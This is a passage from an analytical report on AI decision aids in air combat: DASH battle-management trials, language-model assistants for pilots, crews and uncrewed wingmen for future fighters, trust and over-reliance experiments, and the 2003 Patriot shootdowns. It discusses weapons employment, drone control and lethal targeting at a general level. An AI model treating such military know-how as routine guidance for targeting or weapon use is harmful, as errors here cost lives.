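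The flaws were also subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An expert on that weapon would notice the problem, but one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, which the tools could recommend. Such suggestions help most when they go beyond what the user knows, which is also when the user is least likely to catch a mistake.

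The software did best in the third experiment, in September 2025. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result.

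Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The developers of the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing documents so that their software could process them. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added its effects by hand, so the 97% may not hold for the kind of mistake Claude had described.

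In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a chain. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and the third added supporting aircraft and equipment. If each tool in such a chain is right 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the data analysis was still under way, and quotes one captain's estimate that his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take.

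All of these people were at desks. A battle manager who gets a plan in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes has time to check it. A pilot closing on an opponent may have less than a minute in total, and could need longer than that to notice that an otherwise sensible plan uses an unsuitable weapon.

### Language models that look things up

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes MATE, a Brazilian assistant that answers questions from a manual without an internet connection. MATE divides the manual into overlapping passages of 1,200 characters and finds the five that best match the question. A language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to generate text itself, then writes an answer based on those passages. The model receives at most 4,000 characters, so only about three of the five passages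 reach it in full.

Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five questions, all drawn from one chapter on how two fighters should fight one. The models' average scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. Every pilot gave every model a 3 on the question about the weaknesses of one old formation. Dantas concludes that the fault probably lay in the search for passages, since changing the model did not change the scores.

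The questions tested looking up information in a manual. A typical one asked for the main advantage of flying as a pair, which fighter pilots already know. The pilots did not fly or have to act on the answers. They gave MATE full marks for speed compared with searching the manual, but Dantas did not time them searching it. He calls the results exploratory. MATE's voice input is still too demanding for routine use in flight, so a pilot would have to type the question.

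Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a second assistant, which accepts images as well as text, for analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance photographs. Four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions with the manual open. Three got all ten right and the fourth got eight, and the four took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equalled the lowest of the four and was below the analysts' average of 9.5, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score.

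They also compared three language models on a laptop-class computer, first with a short justification for each answer and then without:

| Model | Score with justification | Time per question | Score without | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 of 10 | 122 seconds | 8 of 10 | 43 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 8 of 10 | 228 seconds | 8 of 10 | 142 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 10 | 44 seconds | 7 of 10 | 3 seconds |

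Only the smallest model answered fast enough to be useful in a fight, and it got three of the ten questions wrong. It was that fast only when it gave no justification, which a user would need to check its answers. Better hardware would shorten response times, but asking for reasons would still slow each answer.

In the second part of the study, the analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand of the task at 6.0 out of 7. They never used the assistant, so the study did not test whether it would have made their work easier. The ten questions were about radio waves and antennas, so the scores do not measure how well the assistant interprets photographs.

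### Ranking the trials

The table ranks the trials by the strength of their evidence that the advice was good, regardless of who received it. DASH comes first because the Air Force compared work done with and without the tools and published figures for both speed and errors. The F-35 test comes just above Starsage because the model it tested ran inside the jet's fusion system.

| Rank | Trial | Who received the advice | Comparison | Main weakness |
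|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DASH, April 2025 | Battle managers | The same people without the tools, then with them | Tools always came second |
| 2 | DASH, September 2025 | Battle managers | People's plans against AI plans | Viability published only for the best tool |
| 3 | DASH, July 2025 | Battle managers | People's plans against AI plans | No overall share of unusable plans |
| 4 | Brazilian image-and-text assistant | Nobody | Software against four analysts | Ten questions |
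| 5 | MATE | Three fighter pilots | Three language models | Opinions about five answers |
| 6 | F-35 identification | F-35 pilot | None published | No accuracy figure |
| 7 | Starsage | Pilots of three types of fighter | None published | Simulated sensor feed, company claims |

Fighter pilots received the advice only in the bottom three trials, and only MATE's developer published any scores. A stronger trial would have the same pilots fly the same missions with and without the adviser. It would also include some wrong advice, as experiments on over-reliance do, so that researchers could count how often the pilots noticed it.

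## Crews and uncrewed wingmen in sixth-generation designs

*Sixth-generation* is a loose term for the fighters that will follow the F-35, and most plans pair them with uncrewed wingmen. Air forces have to decide who will crew these aircraft before better trials of AI advice are available. Britain, Italy and Japan want their joint fighter in service by 2035, so its designers have to plan the cockpit around a forecast of what software will be able to do by then. An air force's choice of crew is good evidence of what it expects and can afford, but it does not show that the forecast is right.

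### What officials have said about the crew

The US Air Force announced the F-47 in March 2025 as a crewed fighter that would fly with drones. It plans to buy at least 185 F-47s to replace the F-22, with a first flight as early as 2028, according to Military Times' *US Navy selects Boeing to build next-generation F/A-XX fighter* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *F-47 test plans take shape at Edwards ahead of 2028 flight*, which relays a War Zone article, adds that the service hopes to field the aircraft in the early 2030s. Much of the programme remains secret, so public descriptions include little about how the pilot and the software will share the work.

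The US Navy chose Boeing in September 2026 to develop the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, for about $20 billion. The F/A-XX will replace Super Hornets and Growlers, many of which have two seats. AVweb's *Navy Selects Boeing to Build Next-Generation F/A-XX Fighter* describes it as a piloted fighter that can control uncrewed aircraft, but Boeing and the Navy have released no technical details.

In 2025, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, director of the Navy's air warfare division, said in Defense News' *F/A-XX could be the Navy’s last piloted fighter, bring greater range* that AI would give aviators a better picture of the battle and improve their decisions. He expected crews to be "more man-on-the-loop than man-in-the-loop". He did not say which tasks he meant, which matters because supervising software that flies the jet is very different from supervising software that fires a missile.

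Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and the British call the aircraft Tempest. In written answers reported in UK Defence Journal's *Britain highlights role of AI in next generation fighter jet*, the defence minister Maria Eagle told Parliament that the aircraft would initially have a pilot, with substantial help from AI. The ministry expected AI to help direct sensors, analyse data and make decisions. Eagle said the ministry had not separately estimated the cost and timing of crewed and uncrewed versions.

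The RAF's *The Tech* says that Tempest will combine crewed, uncrewed and "optionally-manned" platforms, which leaves open whether the fighter itself could fly without a pilot. Janes reports that the British demonstrator has a single cockpit, but its purpose is to reduce technical risk, so the production fighter may have a different layout.

BAE Systems had expected the demonstrator to fly in 2027. In July 2026 another minister told Parliament only that it would begin testing key capabilities by mid-2028, as Portal Obronny's *Następca Typhoona nabiera kształtów. Tempest ma rozpocząć testy w 2028 r* reports. This does not necessarily mean a delay, because a long series of ground tests comes before the flights.

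France, Germany and Spain planned a Future Combat Air System (FCAS) with a new fighter, drones and a network to connect them, called the "combat cloud". France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter in June 2026. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies for failing to agree. The two countries also wanted different aircraft, since France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons. These disagreements had little to do with crew size, so the cancellation is not evidence for or against a second seat.

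France now plans a national fighter that would fly conventional missions in 2040, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Germany intends to decide its next step in early 2027, and its options include joining GCAP or backing a project led by Airbus. Work on the combat cloud continues.

| Programme | Official position on the crew | Official role for AI and drones | Status in November 2026 |
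|---|---|---|---|
| F-47 | Crewed | Flies with uncrewed wingmen | First flight expected in 2028 |
| F/A-XX | Piloted, and possibly the Navy's last crewed fighter | AI supports decisions; the jet controls drones | Boeing chosen in September |
| GCAP | Piloted at first | AI supports sensing, analysis and decisions; drones accompany the jet | Partners signed a £4.6 billion design contract in July |
| FCAS | No joint fighter any more | Combat cloud continues | Joint fighter abandoned in June |

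None of these positions specifies the number of seats. Il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22* suggests that directing several drones may require a pilot and a weapon systems officer. This is a journalist's reasonable speculation, and no air force in the table has stated such a requirement.

### How a pilot directs an uncrewed wingman

Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, applies the division of work from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme to drones. The pilot decides what to attack and the drone works out how to manoeuvre, so the pilot does not fly it by remote control.

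In an October 2026 US Air Force test, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, a jet-powered drone made by the American company Anduril. The pilot sent an updated mission plan over a data link, and the drone's software turned it into manoeuvres, according to DonanımHaber's *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti*. The Air Force has not fully explained how the pilot entered the orders.

For illustration, suppose a pilot wants a drone to look for missile radars 60 kilometres ahead. The pilot, or a planner before take-off, would have to settle five things:

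1. **The task.** The pilot marks an area on the map and orders a search for radars. The drone works out its own route.
2. **The limits.** These could include a boundary, a minimum height, a fuel reserve and whether the drone may use its own radar, which could reveal its position.
3. **Weapon permissions.** The pilot might forbid the drone to fire or require it to ask before each shot. Rules on the use of force restrict how much further the pilot can go.
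4. **Exceptions.** The drone needs to know when to interrupt the pilot, for instance if it finds a radar nobody expected or can't finish the search with the fuel it has.
5. **A lost link.** The drone needs instructions for what to do if it can no longer reach the pilot.

Deciding which events a drone should report to the pilot is difficult. Reporting every new contact takes up attention the pilot needs elsewhere, but if the drone reports too little, the pilot may discover a problem too late to fix it.

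Every option for handling a lost link also has a drawback. If the drone always turns for home, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it carries on with permission to fire, it may act on old information, because at 500 knots it covers about 15 kilometres a minute and friendly aircraft may have moved just as far. One compromise is to let it keep searching but withdraw its permission to fire. This is safer, but an enemy could still stop it from shooting by jamming the link.

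Anduril is considering a tablet in the F-35's cockpit as a first way of assigning tasks to its drone, according to VOV's *UAV Fury bay cùng F-35, tiến gần mô hình “đồng đội”*. A tablet is easy to add to an existing jet, but Walker's warning about reaching for switches in hard turns applies to it too, and a pilot might be unable to redirect a drone when the fight changes.

### Flight trials of the YFQ-44A

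The YFQ-44A first flew in late 2025. In Ryan's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Takes First Flight*, Jason Levin of Anduril says that the aircraft follows a mission plan, adjusts its own controls and throttle, and then returns to land "at the push of a button". In an April 2026 exercise, Air Force personnel learned to operate it from a compact ground station. By July, one of them could launch and land it after a few hours of training.

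In the July exercise, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the drone also flew alongside F-35s. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported this on 14 September and noted that Anduril was still working towards a true teaming demonstration. The F-35 pilots did not control the drone, according to VOV, so the flights did not test whether a pilot can direct it while flying another aircraft. They are evidence that the drone can share airspace with crewed fighters, which it must do before it can be used as a wingman.

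The drone also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target in July, and 24tv.ua's *США отримали ще одного безпілотного "винищувача"* reports that a person still made the decision to use the weapon.

October's flight with the F-22 was much closer to teaming. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, which carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how well. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports how many instructions the pilot gave, whether the drone misinterpreted any, or how much the job added to the pilot's workload.

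DonanımHaber reports that testing still has to cover jamming, lost communications and the control of several drones in heavy combat. The YFQ-44A and its rival from General Atomics are expected to take part in a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, in December 2026.

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June without waiting for these results, four months before it announced the F-22 flight. It wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. Purchases on that scale show considerable confidence that pilots will be able to use the drones. Some of that confidence may come from classified tests, but outsiders cannot check that.

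### How many aircraft one person can direct

Moscioni reports that Anduril designed its software to let a single operator control many drones of different types. The software may be able to connect far more drones than one person can supervise. The October flight involved only one drone, so it could not measure how many a person can handle. Researchers have run simulations in which people at desks supervise several drones, usually slow ones, but a fighter pilot also has to fly their own aircraft.

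In the absence of such a measurement, a simple estimate called *fan-out* shows what the answer depends on:

N = (L + A) ÷ A

Here N is the number of drones, L is the time each can be left alone, and A is the time it then needs from the operator. If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the estimate is (60 + 15) ÷ 15, or 5 drones. The operator spends 15 seconds on each drone in turn and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

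This leaves no time for anything else. By the same estimate, a pilot who can spare only half their attention could direct 2.5 drones, or two in practice. The numbers below are illustrative, but they show how quickly the estimate falls as the situation gets worse.

| Situation | Time left alone | Attention needed | Drones for a full-time operator | Drones for a pilot with half their attention free |
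|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 300 seconds | 15 seconds | 21 | 10.5 |
| Search with some threats | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 | 2.5 |
| Close fight | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.75 | 0.9 |

In this example, a pilot who could direct ten drones on patrol could not give even one enough attention in a close fight. A pilot in a close fight would probably also have much less than half their attention to spare. An air force that based the number of drones per pilot on a quiet exercise could badly overload its pilots in a war.

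Combat also violates the formula's assumptions, the first of which is that drones need help one at a time. If the five drones in the search needed help at random, each for a fifth of the time, two or more would need it at once about 26% of the time. In combat, their needs would overlap more often, because one missile site can threaten all five together. The last drone would then wait 60 seconds for the pilot, and in that time two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots would come 31 kilometres nearer to each other.

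The attention time isn't fixed either. A pilot returning to a drone has to remember what it was doing and find out what has changed. If that adds 5 seconds to the 15, the estimate falls from five drones to four. The drones also aren't independent, since moving one may leave another without cover and give the pilot a second decision.

The formula also assumes that a drone can detect when it needs help. A drone following a false target may have no reason to call the pilot, so the time it operates without help will look long until it makes the mistake. This is the most serious problem, because the formula would rate an overconfident drone as easier to direct than a cautious one.

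Even so, the formula is useful for comparing a second crew member with better software. In the search example, a weapon systems officer who did nothing else could direct five drones, twice as many as the pilot. But if better software let each drone operate unattended for 135 seconds instead of 60, the pilot could also direct five alone, because half of (135 + 15) ÷ 15 is 5. How long a drone can safely be left alone in combat is therefore one of the main questions in choosing between one seat and two, and none of the reports on the YFQ-44A gives a figure for it.

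### The case for a second person

China has built a two-seat version of the J-20, a fighter of the same generation as the F-35. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article noted in 2022 that Western fighters of that generation all had one seat, even for training. It also said Russia's Sukhoi was considering a two-seat Su-75. The article called the reasons for the return to two seats "opaque", but suggested that the next generation might benefit from a weapon systems officer as air operations grew more complex.

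The J-20 is weak evidence for that view because its second seat might be for either a weapon systems officer who directs drones or an instructor. An instructor's seat would suggest that China wanted an easier way to teach new pilots, not that it thought one person was too few in combat.

The US Air Force has debated the question more openly for the B-21, a stealth bomber with two seats. In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, who then led the command responsible for American bombers, signed a memo proposing a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer instead of two pilots. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* (2025) quotes his list of skills the crew would need, including managing sensors, running a battle in real time and changing the plan in combat. The acting vice chief of staff called the memo pre-decisional, and the Air Force had made no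 final decision by November 2025.

Bussiere wanted to keep a crew of two, but he thought the second member should be a specialist in sensors and weapons. This differs from the older pattern, in which air forces kept the pilot and replaced the other crew member with equipment. Defense-Aerospace infers that he expected software to do much of a second pilot's work. The inference is plausible, but it rests partly on unnamed industry sources.

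The B-21, however, is a bomber rather than a fast combat aircraft. When B-2 bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, each round trip took about 37 hours, and two pilots shared the flying. A bomber crew needs a second person partly so that someone can sleep. On a fighter mission of a few hours, fatigue matters less and there is more pressure to decide in seconds. Bussiere's list of skills still applies to fighters that lead drones.

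The best argument against a second seat is that the extra person need not be in the fighter. According to VOV, people at several sites helped operate a single YFQ-44A in July. A colleague on the ground or in a larger aircraft could take over the drones when the pilot was busy, and the fighter could stay smaller. But jamming could cut off that colleague, while a weapon systems officer in the second seat could still speak to the pilot.

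### The case for one pilot with software

DARPA, quoted by Moscioni, argues that one pilot can become more lethal by "effectively orchestrating multiple autonomous unmanned platforms". Moscioni, who joined the US Navy as a pilot of the two-seat EA-18G, expects uncrewed wingmen to improve situation awareness and reduce the risk of overloading the pilot. A drone could fly ahead with its own radar, jam the enemy or carry extra missiles without the fighter moving closer to the threat. Moscioni recommends that the United States keep crewed combat aircraft until the end of the century.

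The Air Force also has a practical reason to work on single-pilot control of drones, apart from any belief that one pilot is best. The F-22s and F-35s it already owns have one seat each, and adding a second would be expensive. If it wants those jets to lead drones, it has to make the job manageable for one person.

The strongest objection is that drones may add more work than they remove. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre forecasts a much higher workload, the opposite of Moscioni's prediction. Both could be right at different times. A drone that searches an area unaided saves the pilot work, but adds work when it finds something it can't identify and needs the pilot to make a decision. DARPA's statement describes what it hopes a pilot will be able to do, and the F-22 flight tested only the simplest version of that.

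### The case for nobody aboard

In November 2026 Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, head of the RAF, wrote in The Telegraph that GCAP was "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". He argued that AI does not get tired, black out in hard turns or become mentally exhausted after a ten-hour mission, according to Taralej's *Великобритания разработва последния си боен самолет с пилот на борда*. He recalled a Second World War doctrine of using "steel, not flesh" to reduce casualties, and proposed "autonomy, not flesh" for the next war.

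Smyth's physical claims are sound. An uncrewed aircraft also has no crew to rescue if it is shot down. Defense-Aerospace notes that if Iran had shot down a B-2 in June 2025, recovering its crew from the middle of the country would have been a major problem. But none of this is evidence that the software would make good decisions. LBC's *RAF chief admits next generation of manned planes could be UK's last* reports that Smyth himself wrote that technology should support human judgement and "not replace accountability".

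Forecasts of the last crewed fighter have been wrong before. In 2015 the Secretary of the Navy, Ray Mabus, said the F-35 would "almost certainly" be the last crewed fighter his department bought. Eleven years later the Navy ordered the F/A-XX, and Donnelly had already made the same prediction about that aircraft. Elon Musk told an air force audience in 2020 that the fighter jet era had passed. These failures are a reason to doubt the predicted dates, but software has improved enough since 2015 that they don't refute the idea that crewed fighters will eventually be replaced.

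The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article gives the best reply to Smyth's case. An aircraft with no pilot on board must rely on a link to someone elsewhere or on software alone. An enemy can jam the link, and even a good link adds a delay that could matter in a dogfight. Software alone would have to handle situations its designers never anticipated, and the article expressed doubt that AI could yet replace a pilot in all of them. An uncrewed wingman partly avoids this choice because it stays near a crewed fighter and so has a shorter link to someone who can see much of the same fight. But this arrangement still needs a pilot in the area, so it cannot justify removing all pilots.

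By 2015 the Air Force had formally required the B-21 to be able to fly with or without a crew, which would let commanders send it uncrewed on missions where they could not expect to rescue anyone. Such an aircraft still has the weight and cost of a cockpit when nobody is in it, so it loses some of the savings of a purely uncrewed design. Ten years after the requirement, officials still described uncrewed B-21 missions as a later step.

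## Trust, over-reliance and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A pilot who leads uncrewed wingmen has to decide how long to leave each one alone and whether to believe what it reports. Checking everything would use up the time the drones were meant to save, but without any checks the pilot is exposed to every mistake the software makes. Trust is *well calibrated* when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Over-reliance means following automation when it is wrong, or failing to check it. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, disuse.

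### When trust is too high or too low

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides from the American company SoarTech, gives a formal test that the researchers Okamura and Yamada had devised. It uses three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the software will do the task successfully.
- P_man is the chance that the person would succeed without it.
- P_trust is the person's own estimate of P_auto.

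A person trusts the software too much if they expect it to do a job better than they would, when in fact they would do it better (P_trust > P_man > P_auto). They trust it too little if they expect it to do worse than they would, when in fact it would do better (P_trust < P_man < P_auto). In both cases, the person gives the job to the less capable of the two.

Suppose software identifies 95% of all contacts correctly, while an operator alone identifies 85%. The operator is generally right to rely on it. But for friendly aircraft with broken transponders, the software might be correct only 40% of the time and the operator 70%. An operator who expects 95% accuracy for these aircraft trusts the software too much, even though 95% is its true average.

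The test leaves out how serious a mistake would be. When an error could kill a friendly crew, it may be worth checking the software even if it is slightly better than the operator. Slightly worse software may still be worth following if there is no time to think. P_auto is also hard to know in situations nobody has tested. Auto GCAS was an easier case because it does one job. Lyons and colleagues link test pilots' trust in it to efforts to demonstrate and verify its reliability.

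### How Air Combat Evolution measured trust

Researchers on Air Combat Evolution looked for signs of pilots' trust during the dogfight because a questionnaire after landing would miss moment-to-moment changes. The University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpits of its two-seat L-29 jet trainers to record pilots' physical responses, and Air Force test pilots flew the jets many times. DARPA also describes a simulator event in January 2023 and plans for further trust flights in the X-62A later that year.

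SoarTech worked on the programme's first phase, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). Taylor lists heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking among the possible measures, along with whether pilots take over and how much attention they give other tasks. Each can have a cause other than trust.

| Signal | What it may show about trust | Another possible cause |
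|---|---|---|
| Raised heart rate or sweating | The pilot is uneasy about the agent | Hard turns and physical strain |
| Frequent glances at what the agent is doing | Low trust | A good habit of checking |
| Steady work on another task | High trust | The other task is urgent |
| Taking over control | Low trust | The agent has made a real mistake |

DARPA's account and Taylor's slides mostly describe methods. Neither gives trust scores or says how many pilots took part.

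In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland and Schnell report on nine pilots who took part in nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots did a mission manager's work while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Three measures were potential indicators of trust: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check it, and their mental workload. These measures agreed with the pilots' answers to conventional trust questionnaires.

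This is useful evidence that trust has measurable effects in flight, but Highland and Schnell had not yet worked out how to tell appropriate trust from too much or too little. To do that, researchers would also have to measure how well the agent was flying at each moment, because a pilot who rarely checks a good agent may be using their time well.

In a later experiment, which the programme partly funded, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to improve how pilots divide their attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, participants did tasks related to the fight during live combat manoeuvres, with and without the system. Control by the autonomous agents was simulated. With the system, participants did their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The gain in performance is encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the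 agent is reliable enough to justify it.

### An experiment with planted errors

The clearest way to test for over-reliance is to give people advice that the experimenter knows is wrong. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, did this in an F-16 simulator with 14 people who had flown military aircraft and 14 with little or no flying experience. Each participant used a tablet to direct four uncrewed wingmen on missions to destroy enemy air defences.

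Every mission had five contacts, some of them decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants had orders to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from individual drones and check the score for themselves. The experimenters made some of the scores wrong:

| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations | Correct |
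|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 5 |

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. The average was 3.82 for missions 2 and 3, which began with good advice, and 2.37 for missions 1 and 4, which began with bad advice. Missions 1 and 3 differed by only one correct recommendation, but participants trusted the system significantly more in mission 3, where the good advice came first. Trust did not differ significantly between mission 3 and mission 2, where all the advice was right.

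The results suggest that early success can keep people from doubting a system later, when they should. But the timing of the ratings may explain part of the result, because participants had little time to lower their scores after the last two errors. Participants followed recommendations more often and identified contacts more accurately in missions that started well. Each new mission seemed to reset their trust.

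In the experiment, the tablet showed participants after each decision whether they had been right. A combat pilot may not find out for hours, or ever, so a mistaken first impression of the software, whether too favourable or too harsh, could last much longer.

At the start, the pilots were more willing to trust technology than the novices, scoring 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58. The pilots were 50 years old on average and the novices 33, so the difference may have come from age rather than flying experience. CAE USA, a training and simulation company, employed both researchers and paid for the work.

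### Losing track of automated tasks

Over-reliance can also build gradually, when a person stops following a task that software has taken over and then has to take it back. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) studied these handoffs with 24 qualified US Army aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer, and software took over some of the work based on its estimate of their workload.

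Vogl and colleagues tested voluntary handoffs, which the aviator agreed to, and forced ones. They paired each type with a transparent display, which showed what the automation was doing and why, and with an opaque one. Every aviator tried all four combinations. The numbers in the table are effect sizes, where 0 means no effect and larger values mean a stronger one.

| Outcome | Transparent display | Voluntary handoff |
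|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (0.35) | Effect depended on the display (0.29) |
| Situation awareness | Poorer understanding and prediction (0.29) | Better understanding across handoffs (0.58) |
| Trust | No significant effect | More appropriate reliance (0.34) |

The strongest effect was that aviators kept better track of the situation when they had agreed to the handoff. To agree to give up a task, a person has to notice that it is being handed over. The finding supports the fighter pilots who told developers of associate systems that they wanted no surprises.

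Transparency had the opposite effect from the one Vogl and colleagues had expected. Reading the explanation gave the aviators a fifth task, which took attention away from the other four. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, and explanations available on demand. But the aviators were not flying or evading missiles during the study. In an emergency that leaves no time for consent, a forced handoff may still be better than none.

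### Getting to know an AI teammate

Crews could avoid reading explanations in flight by learning about the software beforehand. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this with 60 university students and staff, nearly all of them regular video-game players. Each participant controlled one aircraft in a simple computer game and gave commands to a second, which an agent flew using written rules. Together they had to identify targets and find out which weapons the hostile ones carried, which meant flying within range of those weapons.

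Twenty participants read a six-page description of the agent, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 did neither. All then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz about the agent, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Description | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups used the agent differently. Both prepared groups were quicker to give it the dangerous part of the job, for which its aircraft was better protected. Those who had read the description took control of it more often and less often let it choose its own priorities. Practice made people more willing to experiment with the automatic mode, while six people in the other groups avoided that mode because they did not understand it.

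Seven participants micromanaged the agent so much that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. This form of disuse is especially harmful because the person loses the benefit of the software and also neglects their own work. Other participants never sent a command, yet the level of control had no significant effect on scores.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with structured practice and free experimentation. This is sensible, but their experiment did not test the combination, and its participants were not aircrew, so it is weak evidence of how a squadron would respond. Among participants who had read the description or practised, those with previous experience of AI did worse on the quiz, possibly because they expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew.

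### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Errors in all of these experiments had mild consequences. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles made mistakes that killed three friendly airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them using rules that people wrote.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, a two-seat strike jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. It describes this sequence:

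1. **Broad criteria.** Engineers had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, from the many types available worldwide. The resulting description was very broad.
2. **A silent fault.** The Tornado's identification equipment, which should answer a coded radio signal from friendly forces, stopped working. The likeliest cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
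3. **A missing code.** The battery could send the encrypted signal but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
4. **A partial picture.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft.
5. **A wrong label.** As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the criteria. The radar display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.
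6. **The launch.** The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The inquiry often calls the battery's operation "autonomous", by which it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The computer did not fire by itself in this case; a human was in the loop and agreed with the computer's assessment.

The crew had reason to agree with the system. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were watching up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success may have encouraged them to believe the next warning, much as good early advice did in Scielzo and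 Lin's simulator.

Time pressure was only part of the problem, because a minute is long enough for a short radio exchange, even through another battery. The inquiry also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited. But the crew did not know that, and if the contact had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

The label was also weaker evidence than it looked. For illustration, suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every anti-radiation missile fired at it, and that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer the identification signal. Missiles never answer, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile. If the flight path is 20 times as likely from a missile too, the odds become:

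(1 × 100 × 20) : 10,000 = 1 : 5

Even after passing both tests, the contact would have only a 17% chance of being a missile. If the criteria were stricter, so that a missile was 500 times as likely to match them as an aircraft, the chance would rise to 83%. This is why the inquiry's call to base the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have matters so much.

US Central Command found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports the command's conclusion that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributing factors, which also included the airspace routes, crew training and the classification criteria.

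The Tornado's navigator could not have prevented the misidentification by doing his job better. He had checked the identification switches at the right times, and they were in the correct positions. There was a procedure for returning without working identification, but neither he nor the pilot knew they needed it.

### The Hornet, 2 April 2003

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to his carrier. Two Patriot batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching missiles. Their published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet or give more detail about the violations.

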